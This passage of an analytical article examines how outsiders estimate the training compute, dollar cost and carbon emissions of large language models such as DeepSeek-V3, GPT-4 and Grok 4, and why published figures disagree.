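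6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates*, the H800 has the same computing power as the H100 but slower connections between chips. At the H100's 16-bit speed, the training time implies 35% utilization, almost the same as for Llama 3.1 405B.

However, the H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, at 1,979 trillion FLOP per second, and using that speed lowers the implied utilization to 17%. DeepSeek used a mixture of formats, so neither speed is exactly right for the whole run. An analyst who had only the chip-hours might choose the 8-bit speed because the report describes 8-bit training. Assuming 40% utilization, they would get 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 2.3 times the operation count. The 16-bit speed at the same utilization would give 3.8 × 10²⁴, which is 15% too high. Knowing the number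 format therefore makes the estimate worse unless the analyst also lowers the assumed utilization.

The chip-hours are useful for catching very large mistakes. Someone who used all 671 billion parameters in the formula would get 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high. The chips would have had to run at three times their maximum 8-bit speed to do that much computation in 2.664 million chip-hours.

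Checking that parameters, tokens and hours agree rules out errors of a factor of three or more fairly reliably, but not errors of 40%. If DeepSeek had trained on 40% more tokens than it reported, the implied utilization at the 16-bit speed would be 48% instead of 35%, which would not look suspicious.

### How often is 40% the right utilization?

Other developers have also published enough data to add their models to these three Llama models and DeepSeek-V3. Patterson and colleagues give measured speeds for GPT-3 and four large Google language models: T5, Meena, GShard and Switch Transformer. For GPT-3, OpenAI supplied a measured speed of 24.6 trillion FLOP per second on a chip rated at 125 trillion, a utilization of 20%. Epoch AI's collection of utilization figures has a higher value, 25%.

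*Pythia* (2023) lists the chip-hours for eight research models of different sizes, each trained on about 300 billion tokens. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates the utilization for Meta's first large LLaMA model from Meta's published processing speed of about 380 tokens per second per chip.

The last column of the table shows how far an estimate based on 40% would be from the operation count or measurement. For DeepSeek-V3 the table uses the 16-bit speed.

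| Model | Chip | Utilization | Estimate at 40% ÷ comparison figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | V100 | 20% | 2.0 |
| Four Google models | TPU v3 | 28–39% | 1.0–1.4 |
| Pythia, eight sizes | A100 | 22–33% | 1.2–1.8 |
| LLaMA 65B | A100 | 49% | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | H100 | 14% | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | H100 | 25% | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | H100 | 35% | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | H800 | 35% | 1.2 |

Assuming 40% utilization would overestimate compute for 17 of these 18 models, with a median estimate 1.3 times the comparison figure. Eight of the 18 come from a single research team, so the exact median means little, but the direction of the error is fairly consistent. One likely reason is that the published chip-hours include restarts and idle time. For estimates based on total chip-hours, 30% to 35% is probably a better assumption for a large run, and a lower figure for a small model.

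### Estimates made before a disclosure

In the comparisons so far, the analyst knew the developer's figure while choosing the inputs, which makes a close match easier to get. An estimate published before the developer releases a better figure is a stronger test. Few such cases exist, and the most useful ones involve models from 2019 and 2020.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, estimated the training compute of Google's T5 to compare it with GPT-3's. One half of T5 reads the input and the other writes the output, so each token passes through only about half of the parameters. OpenAI therefore used 3 FLOP per parameter for each token instead of 6. For the largest version, with 11 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, this gives 3.3 × 10²² FLOP.

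A year later, Patterson and colleagues published Google's measurement. The run used 512 of Google's own chips for 20 days and took 4.05 × 10²² FLOP, so OpenAI's estimate was 19% too low. Some of the shortfall arose because OpenAI deliberately left out the attention comparisons, which it expected to add less than 10% for most of the models. The standard method of counting 6 FLOP per parameter per token would have given an estimate 63% too high.

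A second case concerns carbon emissions, which depend on the electricity supply as well as the computing. The 2020 paper that introduced Green Algorithms, a public emissions calculator, estimated that training Google's Meena chatbot emitted 164 tonnes. That is 1.7 times Google's later figure of 96 tonnes. Patterson and colleagues also ran Green Algorithms and another calculator on the models in their paper, and the results ranged from 0.53 to 2.42 times Google's figures.

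An influential estimate in *Energy and policy considerations for deep learning in NLP* (2019) had a much larger error. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum estimated that Google's search for a better version of the Transformer, in which software automatically tried many designs, had caused 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. According to Patterson and colleagues, the true figure was 3.2 tonnes, and the estimate was 88 times too high.

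The main reason was that Strubell and colleagues assumed the search had trained every candidate design at full size. To save time and money, Google's researchers had tested the candidates on a small substitute task and scaled up only the best ones. Patterson and colleagues accept that the original paper didn't make the small tasks obvious, and say that Strubell's team made a considerable effort to get the number right.

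The factor of 88 is the error in the emissions estimate, although it is often quoted as the error in the computing estimate. Strubell and colleagues' misunderstanding made the energy estimate 18.7 times too high for an average organisation. The remaining factor of about 4.7 arose because Google's chips and data centres were more efficient than the averages they had used. The factor of 18.7 is more relevant for comparison with Epoch AI's compute estimates. An error of that size would fall outside the range for a Likely estimate but inside the range for a Speculative one.

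Google had an interest in showing that its emissions were low, and outsiders couldn't have repeated its measurements. But Patterson and colleagues explain exactly where the discrepancy came from and thank Strubell for suggestions on the paper.

News coverage also mistakenly presented the emissions of the whole search as those of training one model. By Google's figures, the search took 2.91 × 10²¹ FLOP and training the resulting medium-sized model took 1.03 × 10¹⁹. Even a correct figure for the search would therefore overstate a single training run by a factor of about 280.

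### When the disclosure is incomplete

A new disclosure doesn't always settle the compute figure. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two OpenAI models that anyone can download, reports that training the larger one took 2.1 million H100-hours. That is more detail than OpenAI usually gives, but the total compute still depends on utilization. Assuming 30% to 50% utilization, it is between 2.2 × 10²⁴ and 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

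The larger gpt-oss model has only about 5.1 billion active parameters, which suggests that this range may be too high. At 40% utilization, the chip-hours would train it on 98 trillion tokens, more than six times as many as DeepSeek-V3 used. At 14%, the rate implied for Llama 3.1 8B, they would train it on 34 trillion, still more than twice DeepSeek-V3's total. OpenAI may have used a very large dataset, or many of the hours may have gone to generating answers for reinforcement learning. Without a token count or a utilization figure, an outsider can't tell which explanation is right.

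The hours that developers publish also cover different things. DeepSeek's total of 2.788 million hours for V3 includes 5,000 hours of post-training, or 0.2% of the total, and excludes earlier research and test runs. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model for Indian languages, lists about 53,000 hours for the released version, about a third of them for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. An estimate based on pre-training tokens alone would be nearly complete for DeepSeek-V3 but would miss a large part of the work for the Indian model. The table in that report also excludes discarded runs, retries and experiments, but for one stage it includes all the time the cluster was reserved, including start-up and recovery.

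*Pythia* shows how much the excluded work can matter. Training one model of each size took 136,070 chip-hours. The researchers trained two versions of each model and then had to retrain both sets, which brought the project's total to 544,280 chip-hours. An analyst who mistook that total for the compute used to train a single set would overestimate it by a factor of four.

DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model made by training V3 further, caused similar confusion. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* warned that people often mixed up V3's pre-training with the reinforcement learning that followed. DeepSeek later published a cost for R1, which Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China's Astonishing DeepSeek Model* reported as $294,000 for training on 512 H800 chips. This can't be the cost of training the whole model from scratch, because at the $2 per chip-hour DeepSeek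 assumed for V3, it would buy about 147,000 chip-hours, or 5.5% of what V3's pre-training used.

### How large are the errors?

When the developer of a large language model has published its active parameters, tokens and chip-hours, an estimate of the final training run is probably right to within a factor of two. Leaving out the attention comparisons makes the estimate about 10% too low. Using a standard guess for utilization typically adds an error of 20% to 30%, though the error can reach a factor of two or three for small models or unusual number formats. Epoch AI's margin for Confident entries, a factor of three either way, therefore looks wide enough for models like these.

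The errors of ten times or more come instead from misunderstanding what the developer did, such as which parameters were active or whether a search used full-size models. More careful arithmetic doesn't prevent them, and they are more likely when the developer publishes less.

This is one reason why well-documented models are a poor guide to the rest. Suppose DeepSeek had disclosed only that V3 had 671 billion parameters and had trained on "trillions" of tokens. The number of active parameters would have been unknown, and the dataset could have been anywhere from 2 to 20 trillion tokens. The same formula that works so well with DeepSeek's real disclosures would then have given anything from 4.4 × 10²³ to 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of about 180.

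Developers also choose which runs to document. DeepSeek presented its chip-hours as evidence of economical training, and a company with a wasteful run has less reason to publish the details. The models whose estimates can best be checked are mostly research models, older models or models that anyone can download, and several of them had little post-training. The leading commercial models differ in all these respects, so estimates for them are likely to be at least as inaccurate as those for the documented models.

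## Why do cost figures for the same model differ?

Published cost figures for GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023, range from $40 million to $800 million. They differ partly because OpenAI has never disclosed the chips it used or how long training took. More of the spread arises because the figures measure different things, such as the cost of the final training run, the cost of the whole development effort, or the price of the machines.

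### From operations to dollars

An analyst who has an estimate of training compute can turn it into dollars by working out the chip-hours and multiplying by an hourly price:

cost = training compute ÷ (rated speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 converts seconds into hours. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used this formula for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. They assumed a utilization of 15% to 35% for pre-training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. These are the 10th and 90th percentiles, so each input has a one-in-five chance of lying outside its range.

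DeepSeek-V3 makes a good test because DeepSeek published the real chip-hours. Operation counting puts its pre-training at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the H800's rated speed is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. The two ends of the ranges give these costs:

| | Utilization | Chip-hours | Price per hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 35% | 2.6 million | $1.50 | $4.0 million |
| Most expensive | 15% | 6.2 million | $3.00 | $18.5 million |

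The results differ by a factor of 4.7, although the training compute is the same. The two inputs will seldom both be at their extremes. If they vary independently, 80% of the results fall between $4.9 million and $14.8 million, with a middle value of $8.5 million. DeepSeek's own figure for pre-training, $5.3 million, is near the low end, mainly because its utilization of about 35% was at the top of the range Denain and Wu thought likely. They had assumed low utilization because of the H800's slower connections.

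Cost estimates also depend on the number format used in training. When a developer reports training with 8-bit numbers, Denain and Wu use a rated speed of 1.513 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Using that speed would lower every cost in the table by about a third.

Reinforcement learning is harder to price because generating answers uses the chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu put chip utilization at 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix. Using the midpoint of one range instead of the other, on a logarithmic scale, would change the estimated cost of the same reinforcement learning by a factor of about three.

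Analysts who agree on the chip-hours can still disagree on the cost because they assume different prices per chip-hour. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict about 2.5 million chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3, about 10% below the actual 2.8 million. But its cost estimate of $2.9 million was about half of DeepSeek's $5.6 million. That estimate works out to about $1.16 per chip-hour, whereas DeepSeek assumed $2. Both prices are plausible for such a chip, but they are below the on-demand prices of $2.49 to $2.69 per H100-hour that *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) took from the cloud provider RunPod in April 2026.

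### Renting the chips or owning them

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of a final training run in two ways. The simpler method multiplies the chip-hours by a cloud rental price. For each model, they chose a price that matched the chip, the most likely provider (Microsoft for OpenAI, for example) and the nearest date. They usually used the price for a three-year commitment, even for short runs, because quotes they had requested from cloud companies showed that large customers could pay much less than the listed prices.

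The other method assumes the developer owns the hardware. It amortizes the purchase, spreading the price over the hardware's useful life and counting only the training run's share. An Nvidia A100 chip cost about $15,000 in 2020. Cottier and colleagues multiply a chip's price by about 1.66 to cover the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the network between servers, which brings the A100 to about $30,600. They then assume the hardware loses about 28% of its value each year as better chips appear. By their formula, a new A100 would lose about $1.13 in value per hour of training, and a two-year-old one about $0.59. They add electricity separately, and it averages 9% of the total cost.

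The rental method gives costs about twice as high, on average, as the amortized method. Cottier and colleagues prefer the amortized method for frontier models because the developers usually own their chips or have private rental deals. But the amortized figure leaves out the cost of the data centre building, which a cloud company has to recover through its prices. For a company that owns its chips, the amortized figure is therefore somewhat low, and the rental figure is probably too high.

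Neither method includes the researchers' pay. Cottier and colleagues estimated it separately for four models: GPT-3, OPT-175B (Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3), GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. For these models, they also multiplied the compute of the final run by between 1.2 and 4 (median 2.2) to cover experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning. Staff pay made up 29% to 49% of the resulting total costs.

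The staff costs are rough estimates. For three of the models, Cottier and colleagues assumed that listed contributors had typically spent about a fifth of their working time on the project, at a median full-time pay of $330,000 a year. Much of that pay was company shares, and excluding them reduced the staff portion of the cost to between 19% and 33%.

The estimated 90% range for an amortized cost is 0.3 to 4 times the stated value for models trained on Nvidia-type chips (GPUs). The range is wider, at 0.2 to 5 times, for models trained on Google's TPU chips, which have no purchase price because Google doesn't sell them.

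Only two models had enough published data for a check against the developer's costs:

| Model | Cost from developer's data | Rental estimate | Amortized estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-176B | $1.2 million | $2.0 million | $0.8 million |
| OPT-175B | $2.0 million | $1.5 million | $0.7 million |

The rental estimate was too high for BLOOM, an open research model, and too low for OPT. The amortized estimate was too low for both. The BLOOM comparison is weak because BLOOM's developers reported only a total for the whole project, about $3 million. Cottier and colleagues assigned 37% of that to the final run, based on its share of the project's energy use. Both models' developers published their chip-hours, so the comparisons mainly test the hourly prices. For a closed model such as GPT-4, the chip-hours are also uncertain.

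### GPT-4

Cottier and colleagues estimated that GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million in amortized hardware and energy. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* gave an estimate of $78,352,034, also from Epoch AI but based on rental prices. The second figure is far too precise, because OpenAI has never confirmed GPT-4's hardware or training time.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has given a higher figure. When asked at an MIT event about speculation that GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train, he said it had cost more than that but didn't elaborate, according to TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*.

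*Report on Frontier Model Training* put GPT-4's cost much higher, at half a billion dollars. It based this figure on OpenAI's overall spending and fundraising, including leaks that the company had spent over $400 million on compute and data in 2022. It estimated that renting the hardware for the final run alone would have cost about $60 million on a long contract.

| Figure for GPT-4 | From | What it covers |
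|---|---|---|
| $40 million | Cottier and colleagues | Final run: amortized hardware and energy |
| About $60 million | *Report on Frontier Model Training* | Final run: hardware rented on a long contract |
| $78 million | Stanford HAI | Final run: hardware at cloud rental prices |
| $90 million | Cottier and colleagues | All of development: amortized hardware only |
| Over $100 million | Altman | Unspecified |
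| About $500 million | *Report on Frontier Model Training* | Investment needed to produce the model |
| $800 million | Cottier and colleagues | Buying the hardware outright |

Most of these figures are compatible. The $90 million figure includes experiments and other development work that the $40 million figure leaves out. The $800 million would have bought machines that OpenAI could go on using, and the final run used up only about a twentieth of that sum. The $78 million figure is higher than the $40 million one mostly because renting the hardware costs more than owning it.

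Some estimates disagree even though they cover the same thing. The rental estimates of $60 million and $78 million differ by 30%. *Report on Frontier Model Training* also roughly calculates the hardware cost at $500 million, while Cottier and colleagues put it at $800 million. At least one estimate in each pair must be wrong, but OpenAI hasn't published enough to show which.

Altman's remark doesn't settle the matter either. The AI Index's $78 million was more than a fifth too low if he meant the final run alone, but it doesn't conflict with his remark if he meant the whole project. Computing hardware made up 47% to 64% of development costs for the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied, so $90 million of hardware implies a total of about $140 million to $190 million including staff. It seems more likely that he meant the whole project, but this is inferred from estimates. Even if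 he meant only the final run, the true cost could lie within the amortized estimate's 90% range of about $12 million to $160 million.

The 2024 AI Index quoted Altman's remark on the same page as its own lower estimate and didn't explain the gap. Fortune (2024) reported that $78 million was slightly lower than some earlier estimates. The 2025 AI Index again gave both figures without reconciling them.

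Reputable sites also publish two different Epoch AI cost figures for the same model. Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* (2025) charts the amortized estimates, while the AI Index charts the rental ones, so a model usually looks about half as expensive on Our World in Data.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million and $294,000

DeepSeek published cost figures for two of its models, and commentators misread both. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives a total of $5.576 million for V3: $5.328 million for pre-training, $238,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and $10,000 for post-training. DeepSeek calculated these figures by multiplying its chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, rather than taking them from its accounts. They don't include staff or the price of the hardware.

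DeepSeek said its total excluded earlier research and test runs. The total also seems to leave out the training of an R1-series model that supplied important material for V3's post-training. The 5,000 chip-hours listed for post-training are too few to include that model's training, if it took about as long as R1's.

The figure of $294,000 for R1 is narrower still. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the hours divide as follows:

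| Work | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: 512 chips for 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: 512 chips for 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Creating training data | 5,000 | $10,000 |

DeepSeek spent more than two-thirds of the published cost of R1 on R1-Zero, an experimental model it trained first. The published figure excludes earlier experiments on other chips, the pay of the people who checked some of R1's training examples by hand, and the training of V3, the base model for both R1-Zero and R1. Adding V3's pre-training and long-text training brings the computing cost to about $5.9 million, 20 times the published figure.

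Commentators often compared DeepSeek's figures with figures for other models that covered different costs. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) described V3's $5.6 million as a fiftieth of the cost of comparable models. That would put those models at about $280 million each, above the $192 million that the 2025 AI Index gives for Gemini Ultra, the most expensive model in its main cost chart. A sample article in *Beyond Outlining* (2025), a paper on automated writing, mistakenly attributed V3's cost to R1 and compared it with the "$100+ million" reported for GPT-4. The V3 figure covers a narrow set of costs, and Altman never explained what the GPT-4 figure includes.

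Llama 3.1 405B is a fairer comparison, because Meta published its chip-hours. The AI Index's estimate of $170 million for that model is 30 times DeepSeek's $5.6 million. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares the chip-hours, 30.84 million against 2.788 million, a ratio of 11. The rest of the gap comes from the assumed price. If Epoch AI's cost estimate used Meta's hours, it implies about $5.50 per hour, nearly three times DeepSeek's $2. At $2 per hour, Llama 3.1 405B would have cost $62 million, which is 11 times DeepSeek's figure rather than 30. Part of the price difference may be due to timing, because Epoch AI tries to use prices from around the time the developer obtained the chips.

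DeepSeek never claimed that its $5.6 million figure for V3 included salaries, hardware purchases or research. Some people still took the small total as a sign of hidden costs. A footnote in the 2025 AI Index mentions reports that disputed the figure on the grounds that these items made the real cost much higher. Stanford HAI presents this as a dispute over V3's "stated cost", but the reports don't show that $5.6 million is wrong for the training it covers.

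*DeepResearchEval* (2026), a paper on testing AI research tools, includes an example of the opposite mistake. An automated fact-checker called the $5.6 million an outside estimate that was missing from DeepSeek's paper, but the figure is in the paper's table of training costs. The fact-checker was still right to reject the statement it was checking, which overstated the chip-hours a thousandfold.

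Partial figures for other models can cause the same confusion. A table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists $5.576 million for DeepSeek-V3 and $530,000 for MiniMax-M1 in the same cost column, with a note that the MiniMax figure covers only reinforcement learning. Before that stage, MiniMax trained the model, which has 46 billion active parameters, on another 7.5 trillion tokens. At DeepSeek-V3's utilization and $2 per GPU-hour, that earlier training would have cost about $3.3 million, six times the listed figure.

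*Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on an open language model, reports the time each stage took instead of a single dollar figure. In one stage of fine-tuning, the developers tried four settings in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. That took about 37,000 chip-hours, seven times what DeepSeek lists for all of V3's post-training. Counting only the setting they kept would leave out three-quarters of the computing for that stage.

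### The AI Index cost tables

The 2024 and 2025 editions of the AI Index both charted rental-based estimates from Epoch AI, adjusted for inflation. The 2025 edition rounded most of them to the nearest million or so:

| Model | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | $930 | $670 |
| GPT-3 | $4.3 million | $4 million |
| GPT-4 | $78.4 million | $79 million |
| Llama 2 70B | $3.9 million | $3 million |
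| Gemini Ultra | $191.4 million | $192 million |
| Mistral Large | – | $41 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | – | $170 million |
| Grok-2 | – | $107 million |

The estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra barely changed, but this isn't evidence that they are accurate. Neither developer had released the chip-hours in the meantime, so Epoch AI had little reason to revise the estimates. The Transformer's estimated cost fell by 28%, and the 2025 edition gives no reason. The change for Llama 2 70B may be a revision or a dropped decimal.

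By 2025, Stanford HAI was warning that companies were disclosing less about their training, which made costs harder to estimate. It said Llama 3.1 405B was one of the few 2024 models whose training cost Epoch AI could estimate.

The research chapter of the 2026 edition has no section on training costs. It covers models, computing power, data centres, energy, software, publications and patents. In the sections on models, computing and energy, Stanford HAI gives no reason for the omission. The chapter's closest equivalent to a cost chart is an International Energy Agency index, which shows the price of GPU computation falling by more than 99% since 2006.

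Falling disclosure is a plausible reason, since the 2026 edition notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest models. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the same chapter estimates the carbon emissions from training xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and those estimates also depend on the hardware and training time.

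Epoch AI still estimates training costs and lists cost among the main fields of its database. The writer Dror Poleg uses that data to maintain a chart of the most expensive training runs, with the latest observation from July 2026. The chart shows the cost of a frontier run rising roughly tenfold since GPT-4. But these are amortized estimates in 2023 dollars, so using them to extend the AI Index's rental-based series would understate the cost of the newer models by about half.

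## What can be checked when a developer publishes almost nothing?

To estimate a model's training compute, an analyst needs either its active parameters and training tokens or its chip-hours. The developers of many of the largest recent models have published none of these. For those models, analysts work from executives' remarks, leaks and assumptions about how much each model grew from the previous one, and outsiders can check only parts of the resulting estimate.

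### What developers still disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 possible disclosures about their flagship models and business practices. Nine of the 100 concern computing. They include the compute used in the final training run, the total compute with experiments, the length of the run, the type and number of chips, and the energy consumed. The cost of the model is a separate item.

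The nine computing items belong to a group of 34 about the resources that go into a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of those 34 points, and Mistral and Midjourney earned none. The only one of these items that a large majority of companies met was naming the company that provided their computing, which nine of the 13 did. Knowing the provider helps an analyst choose a rental price, but not work out how many chips the developer used or for how long.

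A developer can earn a point in the index without publishing a figure. Developers that rent their chips may not know how much energy the chips used, so Wan and colleagues also give credit to a developer that admits this and names the company that has the information. This is a reasonable way to score openness, but it doesn't give an analyst a number to use in an estimate.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Some of the fall probably comes from changes to the index, since 55 of the 100 items were new and only nine stayed the same. Data collection also changed. In 2024 every company submitted its own report, but in 2025 six companies didn't, so the researchers had to compile reports for them.

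AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, is clearer evidence of a decline. In 2024 it disclosed that training took 6.0 × 10²³ FLOP and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. In 2025 it disclosed neither training compute nor energy, although it still had the third-highest score of the 13. Meta also became less open. Its disclosures for Llama 3.1 had allowed one of the best checks of compute estimates. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* says that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4.

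Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index shows a similar pattern. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code and made the code open source for only four. In 2020 the two groups were about the same size. An analyst can do without the code if the developer publishes the token count, but for several of the most resource-intensive models, developers don't publish that either.

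### From chip-hours to dollars and carbon

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, shows how far an estimate can go on very little disclosure. Epoch AI started with what it knew about the training of Grok 3, the previous model, and assumed an increase in scale for Grok 4. This gave 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI then used the chip-hours to estimate everything else:

| Result | How Epoch AI calculated it | Estimate |
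|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 246 million hours × 0.7 kW per chip × 2.03 for other hardware × 1.2 for cooling and power conversion × 0.75 for average load | 310 GWh |
| Cost | 246 million hours × about $2 | $490 million |
| Emissions | Electricity × 0.49 kg of CO₂ per kWh | 154,000 tonnes |
| Water | Electricity × about 2.4 litres per kWh | 754 million litres |

An outsider can check most of the multipliers. Epoch AI uses somewhat different ones to calculate power draw for its database, where it multiplies the chips' power by 1.82 for other server hardware and by 1.08 for the data centre's overhead in 2025. With those values and the same 75% load, Grok 4's training would have used about 254 GWh, 18% less than the published estimate. This difference is modest compared with the possible error in the chip-hours, which nobody outside xAI can check directly.

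Epoch AI calculated the cost in two ways and got $490 million both times. In one, it multiplied the chip-hours by a rental price, with a 90% range of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour. In the other, it spread the chips' purchase price over their useful life, took the share for the time the run used, and added electricity at 8 to 20 cents per kWh.

The agreement between the two calculations supports a price of about $2 an hour, whether xAI rented the chips or owned them. It doesn't support the figure of 246 million hours, because both calculations start from it. If xAI had used half as many hours, both would have given about $245 million and still agreed.

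The narrow range for the rental price could also make the cost estimate look more precise than it is. Multiplying that range by 246 million hours gives a cost between $467 million and $541 million. This covers only the uncertainty about the price, although the developer published neither the cost nor the hours.

### Why Stanford HAI's carbon figure is half as large

Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index puts the emissions from training Grok 4 at 72,816 tonnes, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate of 154,000. The two organisations probably used the same figure for chip-hours, so a disagreement about how long xAI trained the model is unlikely to explain the gap.

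In the appendix, Stanford HAI explains that it used a public emissions calculator whose inputs are chip type, chip-hours, computing provider and region. It took the chip-hours from Epoch AI's data or from developers' technical papers. Dividing 72,816 tonnes by Epoch AI's 246 million hours gives exactly 0.296 kg per hour. At the same rate, Stanford HAI's figure for Grok 3, 59,200 tonnes, corresponds to exactly 200 million hours. Two such neat results would be a strange coincidence if Stanford HAI had used other hours.

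The electricity per chip-hour is very different. Stanford HAI substituted Nvidia's older A100 for the H100. Nvidia rates the A100 at 400 watts and the H100 at 700, and the figure of 0.296 kg of CO₂ per chip-hour seems to exclude cooling and networking. If the calculator used the 400-watt rating, it must have assumed 0.74 kg of CO₂ per kWh, which is typical of a grid that burns a lot of coal and about 1.5 times Epoch AI's rate for natural gas.

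| | Epoch AI | Stanford HAI (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 246 million | 246 million |
| Electricity per chip-hour | 1.28 kWh | 0.40 kWh |
| CO₂ per kWh | 0.49 kg | 0.74 kg |
| Total emissions | 154,000 tonnes | 72,816 tonnes |

The estimates of electricity therefore differ by a factor of 3.2, but Stanford HAI's higher carbon rate narrows the gap between the emissions totals. Combining Epoch AI's electricity with Stanford HAI's carbon rate would give 233,000 tonnes, and the opposite combination would give 48,000. All four totals use the same chip-hours, so their spread leaves out uncertainty about the chip-hours, which is the largest source of doubt.

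Epoch AI's inputs fit Grok 4 better than Stanford HAI's. Epoch AI uses the power rating of the chip it believes xAI used, accounts for the power used by the rest of the data centre, and bases the carbon rate on the gas turbines that appear to have powered most of the training at xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis. Stanford HAI chose regions by where the developers' teams were located. That rule is workable for comparing 52 models, but it can assign the wrong electricity supply to any one of them.

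Epoch AI describes only in general terms how it estimated the increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. If it used the inferred 200 million hours for Grok 3, its assumptions made Grok 4's total just 23% higher. When xAI announced Grok 4, it described reinforcement learning at the scale of pre-training, on a cluster of 200,000 chips. That could mean the new training took as many operations as pre-training, took as many hours, or only used a similar number of machines. If reinforcement learning doubled Grok 3's hours, the total would be 400 million, and Epoch AI's other assumptions would give roughly $800 million, 510 GWh and 250,000 tonnes of CO₂.

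Epoch AI acknowledges that xAI's statements are "often vague" and that its own estimates of FLOP and chip-hours are very uncertain, but it gives no range for the chip-hours.

### Grok 4's 3 trillion parameters

The 2026 AI Index also includes a parameter count for Grok 4. To show what careful selection of training data can achieve, Stanford HAI compares Olmo 3.1 Think, an open model with about 32 billion parameters, with "Grok 4's 3 trillion". It gives no range and doesn't call the number an estimate. The discussion links to Epoch AI's database, but the number probably came from xAI. In November 2025 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, told the investor Ron Baron that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were based on a 3-trillion-parameter model.

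A statement from the head of the company is better evidence than an outsider's guess, but this one came in conversation, without a technical description, and didn't include the number of parameters active for each token. An estimate of compute depends heavily on that number. Suppose, for illustration, that xAI trained the model on 20 trillion tokens. Pre-training would have taken 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP if all 3 trillion parameters were active, or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP if a tenth were.

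The chip-hours can't show which total is right, because an analyst could make either one fit by choosing suitable values for the numbers that xAI hasn't published. H100s running at full 16-bit speed for a combined 246 million hours could perform 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the larger total would imply 41% utilization, which is ordinary. The smaller total would imply 4%, which is too low for pre-training, but xAI could have trained on more tokens or spent many of the hours on reinforcement learning.

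The comparison with Olmo has a related problem. A small model may match a much larger one on a test because its developers chose their data well, as Stanford HAI suggests, or because the larger model uses only a fraction of its parameters at a time. Total parameter counts can't separate these explanations.

### GPT-4's leaked hardware

OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI bases its estimate of about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP on what it calls "secondhand reporting" about the hardware and the length of the run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes leaked data of this kind, analysed by SemiAnalysis, which suggest that OpenAI used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days.

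Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers. Running the leaked number of chips at full speed for the leaked number of days would give 6.1 to 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so Epoch AI's estimate implies a utilization of 31% to 35%, about what other large runs achieved. Assuming a utilization of 30% to 50% gives a range of 1.8 to 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the leak is accurate, GPT-4's compute is known almost as well as that of many models with published chip-hours.

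Epoch AI nevertheless labels the entry Speculative, which means a range from about 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This makes sense because the leak could be wrong, incomplete or about a different run, which is a greater danger than a poor guess for utilization. Further arithmetic with the leaked numbers wouldn't reveal such a problem. The plausible utilization shows only that the numbers are believable together, and someone who invented them could easily have made them so.

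Other evidence can still lower the upper end of the range. To reach 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days at 35% utilization, OpenAI would have needed the equivalent of about 217,000 H100s. Epoch AI's estimates, charted by Stanford HAI, show that major chip designers supplied the equivalent of only 280,000 H100s during 2022. That total excludes chips sold before 2022, but OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and can't plausibly have used anything close to three-quarters of that capacity for one model. The true upper limit must be several times lower than the label's figure.

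That doesn't make the label wrong, because Epoch AI applies the same margin to every Speculative entry. An analyst who needs a limit for one model can use evidence specific to that model.

### Did GPT-5 use less compute than GPT-4.5?

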